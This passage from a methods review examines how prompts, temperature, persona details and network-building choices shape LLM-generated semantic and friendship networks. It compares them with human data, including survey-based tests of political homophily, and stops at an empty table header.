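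Qiu and colleagues also found less clustering in the network for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in the one for people (a clustering coefficient of 0.37, against 0.42), but its paths were shorter (an average length of 4.40, against 5.32). They built networks only for people and for Claude, the model whose lists were most like people's, so their results don't show how temperature changes a network.

Two later studies found longer paths in models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 Italian psychology students, split into a more creative and a less creative half. *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?* (Cınar, Robinson and Gedik, 2026) compared GPT-5 with literate and illiterate Turkish adults.

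| Study | Task | Which words the network joins | Path length: model | Path length: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Words beginning with F | Words that the same people tend to list | 4.40 | 5.32 |
| Domanti and colleagues | Two categories, such as animals, and associations with two words | Words that the same people tend to list | 4.38 | 3.43 less creative, 3.33 more creative |
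| Cınar and colleagues | Animals, fruits and household objects | Words next to each other in a list | 4.53 | 4.11 literate, 3.55 illiterate |

There is no standard way to turn a list into a network, as *Cognitive Networks for Knowledge Modeling*, an introduction to the field, points out. The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose one person lists "cat, dog, lion, tiger" and another lists "cat, dog, cow, pig", while a model twice lists "cat, dog, lion, tiger, cow, pig". These are the average path lengths under two simple rules:

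| Rule | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Join words that are next to each other in a list | 2.07 | 2.33 |
| Join all words that appear in the same list | 1.27 | 1.00 |

Because the model lists words in a fixed order, the first rule links them in one long chain, which makes the model's paths longer than people's. The second rule links every word in the model's list directly to every other, so its paths are shorter than people's.

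The difference between Qiu and Domanti must have another cause, because both studies built their networks in nearly the same way. They scored how similarly two words were distributed over participants, then applied a filter called the triangulated maximally filtered graph (TMFG). This filter keeps strong links but arranges them in a fixed pattern of triangles, so networks with the same number of words always have the same number of edges (585 for the 197 words in Qiu and colleagues' networks). Both studies also compared only the words that people and the model had in common.

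The task is a more likely explanation. Animals fall into kinds, such as pets and farm animals, and if a model keeps to certain kinds in certain lists, the network will have separate groups with long paths between them. Words beginning with F don't fall into such kinds. Wang and colleagues' prompts may have added to the effect by having the models play 30 occupations, because a chef and a farmer might list different animals. Domanti and colleagues assigned no occupations and still found longer paths, so occupations can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different models. Separating the effect of the model from that of the task would require giving one model both tasks and building the networks the same way.

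Paths also tend to lengthen as a network grows, and Cınar and colleagues didn't match the networks' sizes. GPT-5 listed an average of 149 words per session over the three categories, compared with 63 for literate adults. GPT-5's paths were much longer than literate adults' for fruits (4.52 against 3.51) but almost the same for animals (4.05 against 4.07). Cınar and colleagues describe GPT-5's clustering as the weakest of the three groups, but its average of 0.11 is slightly above the 0.10 for literate adults.

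Qiu and colleagues' comparison uses only the words that Claude and people share, which solves the problem of size but leaves out most of the words that made the human lists more varied. These 197 words make up 87% of Claude's vocabulary but only 41% of people's.

The statistical tests in these studies also overstate how certain the differences are. Qiu and colleagues randomly sampled half the words in each network 1,000 times, measured each sample and ran a t-test on the results. Domanti and colleagues used a similar procedure. Drawing more samples can make almost any difference significant, and the test doesn't account for variation between groups of people or between runs of the model.

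*Semantic Organization of Human-Generated Word Associations Is More Efficient*, a conference poster by Siew (2025), reports that human word association networks were organized more efficiently than LLM networks. In network science, greater efficiency usually means shorter paths, so this result probably agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings.

### Larger models with a participant's details

Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, collected associations from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the Llama model used for LLM World of Words. They matched the models' trials to just over a million trials by native English speakers in Small World of Words. Each prompt gave the model the cue and the real participant's age, gender, education, dialect and location.

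The models' responses were far less varied than people's, even with these details. Xiao and colleagues measured variety as entropy, which is 3 bits if a cue has eight equally likely responses and 4 bits if it has 16. GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits lower than people's and Llama's was 2.91 bits lower, which is equivalent to having about one-seventh as many equally likely responses.

Both models' networks had more clustering than the human one, the reverse of the result in the fluency studies. Low variety in the models' responses could explain this, because Xiao and colleagues kept every response as an edge, including those that came up once. Suppose a word has four neighbours that are all joined to one another, giving it a clustering coefficient of 1. If six people each add an unusual response with no other links, the word has ten neighbours, only 6 of the 45 pairs are joined, and the coefficient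 falls to 0.13. Removing rare responses from the human network and measuring clustering again would show how much of the difference comes from them.

A network can lack variety and still do well on a standard test. Xiao and colleagues used each network to estimate how closely pairs of words are related and compared the estimates with human judgments. On MEN, a set of such judgments, the correlation was 0.79 for GPT-4o's network and 0.80 for the human one. Similarly, networks with very different edges passed the reaction-time test of LLM World of Words about equally well. Neither test would show that a model's rarer associations are missing.

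Telling the models a participant's education level changed the variety of their responses much less than expected. Among people, those with a bachelor's degree gave more varied responses than those who had finished only high school, by 0.31 bits. The gap was 0.05 bits for GPT-4o and a non-significant 0.02 bits for Llama. The models came closer to the human differences in variety for gender. However, a model could reproduce the difference in variety between men and women and still give stereotyped answers for both.

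Xiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was slightly more human-like than Llama, but they left each model at its default temperature (1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama). Llama's lower temperature could explain its slightly lower variety. Every call also included a participant's details, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

### Changing the association prompt

Few experiments vary an association prompt while keeping the model and temperature the same. The most direct test of persona details is still the pilot in which Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues ran Mistral with and without a participant's profile.

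Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for fluency lists. Their full prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words, and other versions left out some or all of this. People listed an average of 16.9 words. These are the models' averages when the prompt didn't include the number:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Age and education | 37.1 | 37.5 |
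| Nothing about the person | 40.2 | 42.0 |

When the prompt did include the number, both models listed about as many words as people did. Including it therefore affected list length much more than age and education did. List length matters because longer lists add more words to the network and connect more of them.

When the prompt included the number, adding age and education reduced the count of different words from 79 to 69 for GPT-4.1 but increased it from 137 to 150 for Claude. Each figure comes from one set of 106 lists, so the differences could be due to chance. The results for this task don't show that demographic details reliably make a model's answers more varied.

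Changing the task can alter the apparent structure of a model's knowledge. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three psychological tasks to estimate how people and a version of GPT-3 organize concepts. The three estimates agreed with one another less for GPT-3 than for people. That model is several generations old, but the result is a reason not to treat an association network as a complete map of a model's associations.

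No published experiment appears to change the example word, such as "sea", or the number of responses requested, and then compare the resulting networks. The effect of the prompt's language is also largely untested. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vintar, Brglez and Žagar that covers Slovene and English, but its models had received extra training on human associations, so it provides little evidence of how a model without that training responds to a prompt in another language.

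Comparing existing datasets can't isolate the effect of task wording. LLM World of Words and Xiao and colleagues both used a Llama 3.1 model and the same human cues. But Xiao and colleagues began their prompt by explaining the purpose of the research, presented the task as a game, asked for semicolons instead of commas and let the model answer "unknown word". The model's size, the persona details and possibly the temperature also differed, so nobody can attribute a difference between the two networks to the wording.

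### Models without a temperature setting

Researchers often can't repeat these temperature experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qiu and colleagues list no temperature for OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini or for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. They did set it for one reasoning model, Grok 3 Mini, which listed 61 different words at 0.7 and 71 at 1.0. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also restrict temperature. The rules differ between versions, so researchers need to check those for their exact model.

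Models without a temperature setting can still give varied answers. With the full prompt, o3-mini listed 184 different words, more than any other configuration except Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature 1.0, while o4-mini listed 88. Reasoning models can also be sensitive to the prompt's content. Given only a person's age and education, o4-mini listed an average of 76 words, about twice as many as GPT-4.1 given the same information.

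Chat products can hide the temperature setting even when the underlying model has one. Domanti and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, which neither showed the temperature nor let them change it, and Cınar and colleagues used ChatGPT's voice mode. Researchers can run open-weight models themselves and choose any temperature.

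## Experiments with generated friendship networks

In a friendship study, the researcher decides how to word the question and how much information about the group to give the model. The researcher can ask for one persona's friends or for the whole network, and can include existing friendships in the prompt or leave them out.

### Five ways to ask for a network

| Method | What the model sees | Name in Chang and colleagues | Name in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* |
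|---|---|---|---|
| One persona at a time | The persona's own profile and everyone else's | Local | Sequential |
| One at a time, with friend counts | The same, plus how many friends each candidate has so far | Sequential | – |
| One at a time, from a short list | The persona's own profile and 12 random candidates | – | Local |
| Whole network at once | Every profile, with no persona assigned | Global | Global |
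| Repeated revision | Every profile and the network from the previous round | – | Iterative |

When the model chooses friends for one persona at a time, each choice is a separate call, so Cara's friends can't depend on whom Ben picked. When it writes the whole network, it lists pairs of friends and predicts each pair from text that includes the earlier ones. The revision method starts from a network made one persona at a time and runs for three rounds, so any similarity between its results and those of the one-at-a-time method may come from that starting network.

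For 50 personas, asking for the whole network at once took Chang and colleagues about 600 input tokens. Asking one persona at a time took about 30,000, because the list of personas is repeated in all 50 calls. To reach 300 personas, they showed each one only 30 random candidates. Homophily stayed about the same, but density and clustering fell because each persona had fewer people to choose from.

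### Realistic structure, too much sorting by party

Chang and colleagues sampled their 50 personas to match the US population. They generated 30 networks with each of their three methods, using a temperature of 0.8 and putting the personas in a new order each time. They compared these networks with eight real friendship networks, including those of physicians, prison inmates, members of a karate club and workers in a Zambian tailor shop.

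Their main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the model generated the whole network at once, the network had too few ties, too little clustering and too many disconnected pieces. The two methods that used one persona at a time came much closer to the real networks. Chang and colleagues measured the distance from the real networks with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Averaged over six structural measures, it was 0.89 for the whole-network method, 0.36 for one persona at a time and 0.33 when friend counts were added. The best of three classical network models scored 0.50, even though its parameters were fitted to the real networks.

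Friend counts helped the model generate networks in which a few personas have very many friends, as in real networks. But they didn't improve every measure, and networks generated without them had averages closer to the real ones.

The real networks are a loose standard for comparison because their densities, calculated from their published sizes, range from 0.06 for the prison to 0.47 for a group of university freshmen. A generated network can fall within this range without resembling any particular group.

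Chang and colleagues also chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for the main results because it matched the real networks best. The other five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2) all produced far too many ties. Telling each persona how many friends to pick, using random numbers that averaged five, lowered the density in the four models that could follow the instruction. But the networks from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B still often split into two disconnected halves, one for each party.

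The finding about party is more general, because all six models sorted personas by party more than by any other attribute. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so the least. Even so, it went well beyond the level that Halberstam and Knight found among Twitter users in 2016:

| Network | Cross-party ratio | Ties within a party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one persona at a time | 0.18 | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with friend counts | 0.34 | 83% |
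| Twitter users | 0.53 | 76% |

The percentages follow from the ratios that Chang and colleagues report. The Twitter study selected people who followed politicians, so its users were probably more partisan than most. The model's exaggeration may therefore be even larger when compared with ordinary friendships. Studies of face-to-face contact support this. One measure of political isolation was 0.30 among people who trust each other, compared with 0.53 and 0.73 in the generated networks.

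For race and religion, the error seems to go in the opposite direction. With friend counts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cross-group ratio was 0.80 for race or ethnicity and 0.81 for religion, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 among Americans' close confidants in 2004. Part of this gap may arise because personas can pick anyone on the list, while people mostly befriend those they meet at home, work or church. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid using race and religion, but they did not test this.

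### What changed the party result and what didn't

In a roster of 50 personas, party may correlate with race or age, so a model that ignored party could still appear to sort by it. Chang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the attributes among the personas, which broke these links but kept the size of every group. Party remained the strongest influence by far. They then showed the model one attribute at a time. Sorting increased for every attribute, since the model had no others to use, but it was still greatest for party. When they showed party and one other attribute, party had the stronger influence each time.

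They also asked the model for a short reason for each choice. Party appeared in 86.7% of the reasons and religion, the next most common, in 43.0%. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choices, but these fit the other evidence.

Adding interests didn't weaken the sorting by party, because GPT-4o had written the interests and based many of them on political stereotypes. It gave "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and "conservative politics" to 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. When the prompt listed only interests, sorting decreased for every attribute but was still strongest for party. Deleting the party label therefore doesn't prevent sorting by party if the rest of the profile indicates it.

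Changing the temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1.0 made no significant difference. Asking for reasons or adding "Pay attention to all demographics" to the prompt, which Chang and colleagues also tried with GPT-4o, made no significant difference either. The prompt changes add an instruction but never reword the question, so they provide little evidence about prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. They also don't vary the order of a persona's attributes, which Tonin and colleagues later did with personas based on survey respondents.

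Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo friend counts had a much larger effect, raising the share of ties that cross party lines from 9% to 17%. A researcher measuring how strongly the model separates the parties could have reported either figure, depending on whether the model received friend counts.

### One roster, 192 networks

*When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, from May 2026, varies more of these choices. It adapts the code of Chang and colleagues and uses the same 50 personas throughout, each with the five demographic attributes and a list of interests. The models are GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all at temperature 0.8. Each condition has two networks generated with different seeds.

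| Part of the study | Cultural framing | Prompt language | Method | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | US, India, Japan, Brazil | English | One persona at a time | 24 |
| Method | US, India, Japan, Brazil | English | Short list, whole network, revision | 72 |
| Language | US | English, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese | All four | 96 |

English prompts with a US framing appear in all three parts, so the 192 networks cover 84 different conditions. No network combines a non-US framing with a language other than English.

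Cultural framing had its clearest structural effect on the share of personas in the largest connected component. For the one-persona-at a-time method, this share was highest under the Indian framing, at about 92%. For the short-list method, it was lowest under the Japanese framing. The whole-network and revision methods produced more fragmented networks, in which the largest component rarely held more than 75% of the personas.

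To measure homophily, the GPT-4.1 study uses a same-group ratio:

same-group ratio = share of ties within a group ÷ share expected by chance

A ratio of 1 means no sorting. The roster has 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so the chance share for party is:

(26/50 × 25/49) + (24/50 × 23/49) = 0.265 + 0.225 = 0.49

Party had the highest ratio in most conditions under three of the four methods, all except the whole-network method. In the averages for GPT-4.1 mini, age's ratio was higher under the whole-network method (1.822) than under any other, and party's was lower (1.610). The study concludes that asking for the whole network replaces party with age as the main influence on friendship.

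### Why the ratio can't rank attributes

Party's chance share on this roster is 0.49, so a party ratio of 1.61 means that about 79% of ties (1.61 × 0.49) join members of the same party. The ratio would reach its maximum of about 2.04 (1 ÷ 0.49) if every tie did. Interests have a chance share of 0.046, so their ratio could reach 21.7. With the whole-network method, the ratio for interests was 2.111, higher than party's maximum, although fewer than 10% of ties joined personas with the same interests.

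A fairer comparison asks how far the network has moved from chance towards complete separation:

(observed share − chance share) ÷ (1 − chance share)

This equals 1 minus the cross-group ratio and is usually close to assortativity. Whatever the group sizes, it is 0 when cross-group ties are as common as expected by chance and 1 when every tie stays within a group.

| Attribute, whole-network method | Chance share | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Ties within a group | Distance from chance to complete separation |
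|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 0.046 | 2.11 | 21.7 | 10% | 5% |
| Age | 0.32 | 1.82 | 3.1 | 59% | 40% |
| Religion, Hindi prompt | 0.34 | 1.74 | 2.9 | 59% | 38% |
| Party | 0.49 | 1.61 | 2.04 | 79% | 59% |

The rows for age and religion assume the roster and three age groups of Chang and colleagues, whose roster has the same numbers of Republicans, Democrats, Protestants and unreligious personas. On that assumption, interests have the highest ratio and party the lowest, but in the last column party ranks first and interests last. Party is therefore still the strongest influence when the model writes the whole network. Age would match party only if its chance share were about 0.42 or more, as it would be with two age groups of similar size.

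The GPT-4.1 study names age as the dominant attribute by comparing ratios across attributes, although it warns that these ratios aren't directly comparable and gives interests as the example. The ratios can be used to compare methods for a single attribute, because the roster is fixed and the share of matching friendships expected by chance for that attribute is therefore the same under every method. The safer conclusion is that the whole-network method increased sorting by age and reduced sorting by party.

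The same reasoning supports comparing languages. With a US framing, religion's ratio was well above its English level when the prompt was in Hindi, and it peaked at 1.74 with the whole-network method. Party's ratio stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 across all four languages and methods, which the study calls "remarkably language-invariant". Yet across that range, the share of ties within a party rises from 77% to 88%, so the share between parties falls by almost half, from 23% to 12%. Some of that difference may come from the method rather than the language.

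Two networks per condition also leave a lot of uncertainty. If they gave party ratios of 1.60 and 1.64, the usual 95% interval for their mean would run from 1.37 to 1.87, because two values are too few to estimate the spread well. Averaging over the three models helps only if the condition affects them all in the same way. The 1.74 for religion is the highest of 16 combinations of language and method, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

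### How far apart the three models are

Two networks with equal same-group ratios can connect different people. To compare individual ties, the GPT-4.1 study uses edge distance, the share of possible ties present in only one of the two networks. With 50 personas and directed choices, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible ties.

The networks from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were 0.09 to 0.10 apart, which means they differed in about 220 to 245 ties. Networks from GPT-4.1 nano were about 0.19 to 0.24 from those of the other two models, and GPT-4.1 and nano were the furthest apart in all three parts of the study. The study therefore treats mini, but not nano, as a reasonable substitute for GPT-4.1.

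Whether 0.10 is a small distance depends on how many ties the networks have. If two networks each contain 15% of the possible ties, a distance of 0.10 means that they share two thirds of their ties. But the networks produced by whole-network prompts contained only 5.6% of the possible ties on average. Two networks of that density would be just 0.112 apart if they had no ties in common, so at a distance of 0.10 they would share only about a tenth of their ties.

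Edge distance also doesn't distinguish choosing different friends from choosing more of them. Suppose GPT-4.1 picks five friends for each persona, and nano picks the same five plus ten others. The distance is 10/49, or 0.20, about the size reported for nano, even though nano's network includes every tie in GPT-4.1's. Dividing the number of shared ties by the number that appear in either network would solve the first problem, and reporting each model's density would help with this one.

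Despite these differences, all three models gave the same broad ranking of attributes by ratio. A study that needs only this ranking might be able to use nano, but a study that simulates how a rumour or disease spreads from person to person would depend on the individual ties.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

The GPT-4.1 study suggests that age affects ties more under the whole-network method because models use subtler information less reliably in long prompts, while age is easy to identify in a list. But the one-persona method also lists everyone, and its prompts are about as long. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, each one-persona call used about 609 input tokens, and the whole-network prompt used 607. Unlike the one-persona prompt, the whole-network prompt assigns no persona and asks for all the ties in one reply. Running both methods with 10, 25 and 50 personas would show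 whether the length of the list matters.

The study attributes the Hindi result to the importance of religion in social life in Hindi-language text. This is plausible, but 39 of the 50 personas are Protestant or unreligious. If the roster is that of Chang and colleagues, the other 11 are Catholic, and the prompts contain none of the religious divisions most discussed in Hindi. The result could also come from a single translated word, such as the one for "unreligious". Native speakers translated the prompts and checked them by translating them back, but only testing a second Hindi version could separate the effect of the language from that of the wording.

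The cultural framings have a similar problem, because the personas keep their American parties and religions in every country. Keeping the personas fixed isolates the effect of naming a country in the prompt, but it doesn't show how a model would connect Japanese or Brazilian people.

Networks that GPT-4.1 mini generated one persona at a time had a clustering coefficient of 0.61, compared with 0.45 in real networks and 0.19 in random networks as dense as the real ones. Sorting by attribute is enough to create many triangles of mutual friends. If all the ties in the random network had to stay within a party, each party would be about twice as dense and the clustering coefficient would rise to about 0.39. Sorting by religion and age as well would raise it further. A third explanation, from the GPT-4.1 study, is that LLMs have absorbed the human tendency to befriend friends of friends. But when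 the model generates one persona at a time, it isn't shown who is friends with whom, so it can't deliberately complete a triangle.

The whole study is also limited by its use of a single roster, with two parties of nearly equal size. If Chang and colleagues used the same roster, the two studies agree about party using different models but the same 50 people.

### The party result without a fixed roster

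*Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) grew a network from four members to 350 instead of using a fixed roster. Each newcomer saw the friend counts and one attribute of 50 random members and had to pick exactly three as friends. The attribute had two values, such as liberal or conservative. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku.

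Averaged over the models, political orientation again produced the most sorting, as measured by assortativity, which has the same maximum for every attribute. This supports the earlier results. Sorting would probably be weaker with fuller profiles, though, because Chang and colleagues found that showing one attribute alone increases its effect. GPT-4o mini came close to complete separation on almost every attribute. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert dropped one attribute, active or passive interests, after the models gave inconsistent results for it.

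Gender had one of the lowest average homophily scores, but a single score doesn't show the difference between men and women. About 45% of new ties went from one woman to another and 25% from one man to another. If men and women each made half of the choices, men picked women about half the time, while women picked men about a tenth of the time. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where ties between women were 43% more common than chance and ties between men were at chance. In both studies, the models favoured women as friends.

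### Which patterns persist across temperatures and settings

Papachristou and Yuan (2025) ran the widest test of temperature, in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.5 and 1.0. They also varied the setting in the prompt between a school, a workplace and a community.

The preprint *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 personas, each with a random hobby, favourite colour and location, could choose up to five friends. Assortativity was positive for all three attributes in every model and setting. Sharing a favourite colour mattered about as much as sharing a hobby, while sharing a lucky number mattered much less. Assortativity remained positive when the models gave a reason before naming a friend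 instead of after.

A second experiment used real Facebook friendships from three US universities. Papachristou and Yuan removed one of a student's friends, then asked the model to pick a friend for that student from a list of 15 that included the removed one. They fitted the choices to this formula:

chance of picking a candidate ∝ popularity^a × similarity^b × common friends^c

Popularity is the candidate's number of friends, and similarity is the number of shared attributes, both rescaled. If b is 2, a candidate who is twice as similar is 2², or four, times as likely to be picked, other things being equal. The preprint gives b for GPT-4 at each temperature:

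| University | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Swarthmore | 1.62 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

The preference for similar people weakened slightly at the highest temperature but never came close to disappearing. In all nine cases, similarity had the largest exponent, followed by common friends and then popularity. Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. On the Caltech data at temperature 0.5, the similarity exponent b was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.43 for Llama 3 70B, so doubling a candidate's similarity made Claude 1.5 times as likely to pick that person and Llama 5.4 times as likely.

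The preference for popular people was less stable, and it changed with both the temperature and the prompt. In a growing network of 200 personas without attributes, GPT-3.5 concentrated the ties on a small core at a temperature of 0.5, while at 1.5 the network resembled a standard model in which popular people gain friends faster. When Papachristou and Yuan replaced the lists of each candidate's friends with friend counts, nearly everyone chose the same few people and the networks became star-shaped. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that newcomers chose the most popular members when they saw only counts. Chang and colleagues, however, got more realistic networks with counts, while lists of friends led to far too many ties. Their prompts also described each persona, so the model had other grounds for choosing.

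Papachristou and Yuan gave similar choices to about 200 US adults, half in a college scenario and half in a company. Each person saw three candidates, described by friend count, common friends and similarity. People and models ranked these three influences in the same order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a random ranking would match one time in six. The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's.

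The preference for similar people reversed in the experiment with data from a real company. There, b was negative for every model, ranging from −0.36 for Llama 3 70B to −2.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The only attribute was whether someone was a manager, and in the models' stated reasons, subordinates chose managers to advance their careers. Papachristou and Yuan describe this as adapting to the context. But using the company data changed the attribute and the network as well as the setting. In the experiment with hobbies and colours, where the prompt changed only the setting, personas at work still preferred people like themselves.

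## Generated networks compared with data from people

The friendship experiments show how much a result changes with the prompt, but not which version is closer to real life. Including friend counts in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of cross-party ties, and determining which share is more realistic requires data from people. Such data can also reveal an error that all the prompts share, which rewording alone would not expose.

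Chang and colleagues compared their generated networks with real networks of people unrelated to their personas. In an October 2026 study, Tonin and colleagues instead based each persona on a survey respondent who had also reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans. This let them compare the friends a model chose for a persona with the contacts that respondent reported.

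### A thousand networks of the same 100 people

The respondents came from the American National Election Studies 2020–2022 Social Media Study, a national survey. Tonin and colleagues drew 100 of them to match the survey population on gender, age, race or ethnicity, and education. Each persona listed those four attributes plus state, religion and vote. Of the 100 respondents, 43 had voted Democratic in the 2020 presidential election, 34 Republican and 3 for an independent, and 20 had not voted.

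| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| Candidates shown per prompt | 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 |
| Temperature | 0.1 or 0.7 |
| Position of the vote in the description | First or last |
| Runs of each combination | 10 |

This gives 1,000 networks in total. All five models date from 2024, and the two largest ran in a compressed form, so the results are weak evidence about newer models.

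The model answered yes or no when a prompt contained one candidate, and returned the ID numbers of the people the persona would befriend when it contained a list. For each network, the model evaluated the other 99 personas once as candidates for every persona, which took 9,900 calls with single candidates and about 200 with lists of 50.

Tonin and colleagues judged structure using the reciprocal network, which includes only mutual choices, because these are easier to compare with real friendships. They counted each persona's contacts mainly using the nomination network, which includes all choices.

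### What it takes to look like a real network

To decide whether a generated network's structure was plausible, Tonin and colleagues measured 57 real friendship and similar networks from 13 datasets. For each of five measures, they took the range that covers the middle 95% of the real values. They weighted the datasets equally, so that one with 38 networks didn't count for more than one with a single network. A generated network passed if all five of its values fell within these ranges.

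The last two columns show average values for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.1 with the vote listed last.

| Measure | Accepted range | Lists of 5 | Lists of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 0.68 to 11.44 | 24.9 | 6.7 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0 to 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Share of personas in the largest component | 0.11 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Average path length, adjusted for size | 0.48 to 2.14 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
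| Modularity | 0.21 to 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Only 332 of the 1,000 networks passed, and the number of candidates per prompt made an enormous difference:

| Candidates per prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that passed | 2% | 0% | 20% | 64% | 80% |

The ranges are wide enough that a network with no clustering could pass, as could one whose largest piece held only 11% of its members. Every network with an acceptable average degree also passed on the other four measures, so the result depended on whether the personas had few enough mutual friends on average.

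List length affects how many friends each persona picks. Suppose a model picks three people from every list. With lists of 5, a persona is shown 20 lists and picks about 60 friends. With lists of 50, it is shown two lists and picks six. In practice, the models picked more people from longer lists, but not proportionally more. Given candidates one at a time, Mistral accepted almost everyone.

None of Mistral's 200 networks passed, but every network from the other four models passed with lists of 50. A researcher could therefore have made those four models look realistic just by lengthening the list.

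### The position of the vote

Political sorting, measured by assortativity, depended strongly on the model. In the reciprocal networks with lists of 50 and a temperature of 0.1, assortativity ranged from below 0.1 for Mistral to about 0.94 for Llama 3.1 70B.

With the same lists and temperature, placing the vote first in the description raised assortativity from 0.82 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.41 to 0.52 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.65 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 72B. Assortativity hardly changed for the other two models.

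The effect reversed under other formats. With single candidates, placing the vote first lowered assortativity from 0.58 to 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.50 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B. A study that tested attribute order with only one list length could have reported either direction as the general effect, depending on the length used.

### From friends to an error score

The survey asked, "How many of your friends or family are Democrats?", and the same about Republicans. Answers ran from 1 (none of them) to 5 (all of them). To put a persona's generated friends on the same scale, Tonin and colleagues calculated the share from each party and divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts. A share below 0.2 became category 1, a share between 0.2 and 0.4 became category 2, and so on. The error for one persona and one party is:

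error = category from the generated network − respondent's answer

Suppose a persona picks 20 friends, of whom 14 are Democrats, 3 are Republicans and 3 are neither. The Democratic and Republican shares are 0.70 and 0.15, which become categories 4 and 1. If the respondent answered 3 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, the errors are +1 and −1, meaning the persona has too many Democratic contacts and too few Republican ones.

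The mean signed deviation is the average error over a group. It shows the direction of the error, but opposite errors cancel. If one persona's error is +2 and another's is −2, the average is 0 although both are wrong.

The table gives average errors at temperature 0.1 with the vote listed first. The five models' rows use lists of 25. The first row gives the respondents' average answers, calculated from the reported errors.

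| | Democrats' Democratic contacts | Democrats' Republican contacts | Republicans' Democratic contacts | Republicans' Republican contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average survey answer | 3.51 | 2.12 | 2.44 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.47 | −1.12 | −1.44 | +1.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.49 | −1.12 | −1.01 | +1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.86 | −0.88 | −1.14 | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.58 | −0.95 | −0.64 | −0.20 |
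| Mistral 7B | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Mistral 7B, one candidate at a time | −0.51 | −0.12 | +0.56 | −1.26 |

The two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave personas too many contacts from their own party and too few from the other. Chang and colleagues found similarly exaggerated sorting in other models. The larger Llama model matched the survey less closely than the smaller one.

Tonin and colleagues describe Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B as mainly underestimating Republican contacts. The last row suggests an explanation for Mistral. With single candidates, it accepted nearly everyone, so each persona's friends had about the same politics as the whole group. Republicans make up 34% of the group, which is category 2, but Republican respondents' answers averaged 3.26. A model that selects friends without regard to politics will therefore give Republicans far too few Republican contacts. With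 lists of 50, Mistral's errors were close to those in the last row, so the cause may be that party had little effect on its choices, rather than a bias against Republicans.

The same reasoning explains why, for several models, the single-candidate format came closer to the survey than lists did, although almost none of its networks had a plausible structure. If a model accepts nearly everyone, all its personas fall in the middle of the scale, where many respondents' answers also lie. The average error can then be small even if the model chooses friends poorly.

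### Stable and wrong

Temperature, attribute order and list length generally changed these errors less than the choice of model did. Llama 3.1 70B with lists of 50 is the most extreme case. Its 40 networks, ten for each combination of two temperatures and two attribute orders, all passed the structural test. In every network, all 34 Republican personas fell into the lowest category for Democratic contacts, so the average error was always −1.44, the largest negative error the scale allows for this group.

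Without the survey, a researcher could have varied the temperature, changed where the vote appeared in the prompt, repeated every run, and reported a robust finding that Republicans have almost no Democratic friends. That finding would correctly describe this model's choices under these prompts, but it would be wrong about the survey respondents. Testing more prompts of the same kind would only have made it look more reliable.

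Llama 3.1 8B shows that the order of attributes can still matter a great deal. With lists of 50 and a temperature of 0.1, Republican personas' errors were as follows:

| Position of the vote | Democratic contacts | Republican contacts |
|---|---|---|
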